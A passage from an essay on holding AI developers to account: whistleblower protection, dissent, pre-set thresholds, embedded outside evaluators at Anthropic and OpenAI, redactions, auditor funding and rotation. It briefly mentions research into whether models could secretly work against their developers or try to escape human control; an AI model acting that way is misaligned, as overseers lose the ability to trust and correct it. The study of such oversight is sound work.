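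Whistleblower laws protect people who can't stay anonymous. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief their directors every quarter. The briefings could take a warning past every level of management, a route the engineers at Thiokol didn't have.

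The protection mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, and it doesn't cover conversations with journalists. An engineer who, like Roger Boisjoly, can't quantify her concern may be unsure whether the danger is specific enough to qualify for protection.

SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers, so it also might not protect an employee who confides in an outside researcher. The blogger thezvi describes a possible example in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during a collaboration with outsiders on safety. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, their former colleagues now have a reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders.

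Money may encourage people to speak more than protection does. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82 per cent said the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and only 14 per cent elsewhere. It would be hard to reward warnings about catastrophe this way, because there is no money to recover before an accident happens.

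### Appointed critics

When everyone in a meeting agrees, the chair can ask someone to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested this in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Some groups had a member who really held a minority view. Others had a member the experimenters had told to play devil's advocate, and these groups either knew she agreed with the position she defended, knew she disagreed with it, or didn't know what she thought. A real dissenter led to better solutions than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate.

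Surprisingly, an advocate who believed her own arguments did worse than a dissenter. Perhaps her colleagues expected her to drop the subject when the exercise ended, so they felt no need to persuade her or find a solution she could accept. *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (Nemeth and colleagues, 2001) reports a related experiment, which found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

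An appointed critic seems to be better than none. Schwenk (1990) combined the results of many experiments and found that groups made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. A company would do best to look first for someone who really disagrees, although few such people may have joined or stayed. It can also ask an appointed critic to demonstrate a problem. If colleagues can see that a security tester broke into the system, they don't need to believe that she is sincere.

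### Deciding in advance and paying in cash

Medicine offers good evidence that it helps to say beforehand what would count as success. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart treatments and supplements that a US government institute funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, but only 2 of the 25 published later did. The main change was that researchers had to register in advance which outcome they would measure, so they could no longer search the data for one that had improved. Better routine care may also have made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit.

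A threshold set in advance is less useful when the company itself decides whether it has crossed it. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read both versions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public report alone would not have shown how close the judgement was.

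Paying safety staff in cash rather than shares would remove one reason to judge such cases in the company's favour. The evidence is indirect and suggests the benefit would be modest, since the agents who valued E-Settle favoured their own side even when paid a flat fee. Still, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants its outside evaluators to own none of its shares and not to depend on it financially, and it is odd that the company exempts its own staff from this standard. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, presumably has a very large stake.

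### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this and spoke of "employee-like access". Such evaluators could combine an insider's evidence with an outsider's independence. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, and one difference is that banks don't choose their examiners.

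In October six METR employees began working at Anthropic, with company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's account of its biological and chemical risks.

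OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and its terms are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
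| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | What OpenAI withholds for technical, security or trade-secret reasons |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff, with OpenAI brought in before substantive talks with others |
| Company's control over reports | No veto, but narrow redactions | Redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
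| Evaluators' response | May publicly question redactions | May explain how redactions affect the conclusions |

Critics said OpenAI's terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. She also wanted them to interview employees freely, because employees can point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

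The assessments are also narrow. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, although it had proposed a broad survey. Transluce has six weeks to examine some of the company's tests. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. But he thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, and he welcomes the investigations as a start.

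Access is also of little use without enough time. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that METR's two investigators and a colleague from another non-profit had only six days at OpenAI to study the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

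### What may they publish?

Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised evaluators editorial freedom in September. In early October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies were still seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic had nevertheless been able to review and edit METR (2026), a September summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5. By mid-October, Anthropic had given up any veto over the conclusions of METR's embedded team.

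The most informative result so far comes from a separate project that began before the embedded programme. METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and in November estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say which depended on the redacted evidence.

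McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger METR was worried about. That is a serious reason, but it would also be a convenient one for a company about to sell shares to the public. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator therefore has to judge whether a company has passed, and other researchers can challenge that judgement only if they see the evidence.

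Readers can sometimes learn from a redaction. Apollo may publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if the company formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that the company refused to confirm something. Suppose a fifth of what employees say is alarming, and OpenAI refuses to confirm 60 per cent of the alarming statements and 5 per cent of the reassuring ones. A statement it refuses to confirm then has a 75 per cent chance of being alarming. If OpenAI instead refused to confirm half of the reassuring statements, to protect its secrets, that chance would fall to 23 per cent. A company that withholds a lot can therefore hide bad news without making any one refusal look suspicious.

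The timing of publication is another point of negotiation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but if a finding is about whether a model is safe to launch, a delay might keep the public from hearing about it until after the launch.

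### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. The auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this system for a randomly chosen group of factories. Each was assigned an auditor at random, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These changes made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made the changes together, so the main result doesn't show how much each contributed.

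AI companies choose their own evaluators, much as Gujarat's factories did, but METR takes no fee. Donations fund it, though companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR can't do this work without access, and a company that disliked a report could offer less next time. So far Anthropic has done the opposite. In May METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. By October the company had given METR far more access.

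Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire is said to have turned OpenAI down, which counts in its favour, but an assessor has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with a company that might buy it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

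Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed at the White House in September to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the agreement is voluntary. Illinois's audit law, SB 315, makes outside review a legal duty, so a company can't cancel it after an embarrassing report. Even when outside review is required, companies that choose and pay their auditors can look for a lenient one, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that some would find one. A regulator could make evaluators more independent by assigning them and paying them from a fund to which every company contributes.

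### Do long placements turn evaluators into insiders?

After the financial crisis, David Beim of Columbia University reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised large banks. One person he interviewed claimed to have seen examiners adopt the outlook of the bank they were examining within three weeks, which is known as "capture". This is one person's recollection, but it is a reason to doubt that evaluators who work inside a company will keep an outsider's view.

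Financial auditing has a much longer record. In the United States, the partner who leads a public company's audit must be replaced after five years, but the audit firm may stay indefinitely. The European Union generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though it allows some extensions. Supporters of rotation expect long-serving auditors to grow too friendly with their clients, while opponents expect new auditors to miss problems.

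The evidence on firms mostly favours the opponents. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client, and found no sign that they were more common after a long relationship. Companies in trouble may change auditors more often, which could explain part of this. But in Italy, where the law forced companies to change firms after nine years, Cameran and colleagues also found that audit quality was lower at the start of a relationship than near its end.

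The effect may be different for individuals than for organisations. In Australia, Carey and Simnett (2006) found that audit partners who had worked with the same client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might not survive. Together, these studies suggest changing the evaluators but keeping the same organisation, so that new evaluators inherit their predecessors' notes.

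This evidence suggests that OpenAI's assessors are more likely to know too little than to become too friendly, since their placements last weeks or months. METR's team at Anthropic may face the opposite problem. To prevent leaks, its members can't share their work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This leaves them few people outside the company with whom they can discuss what they see there. Collins's sociologists relied on a community of such people to keep their distance from their profession. Reuters' sources said that companies had also discussed stopping evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. That would protect trade secrets, but it would remove the easiest way to notice that one company's normal practice is unusual.

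METR could replace two of its six evaluators at a company every year. Nobody would stay longer than three years, and at least four of the team would always have a year's experience. Those who left could return to METR with a good idea of what to ask the next company, even if they couldn't repeat the first company's secrets.
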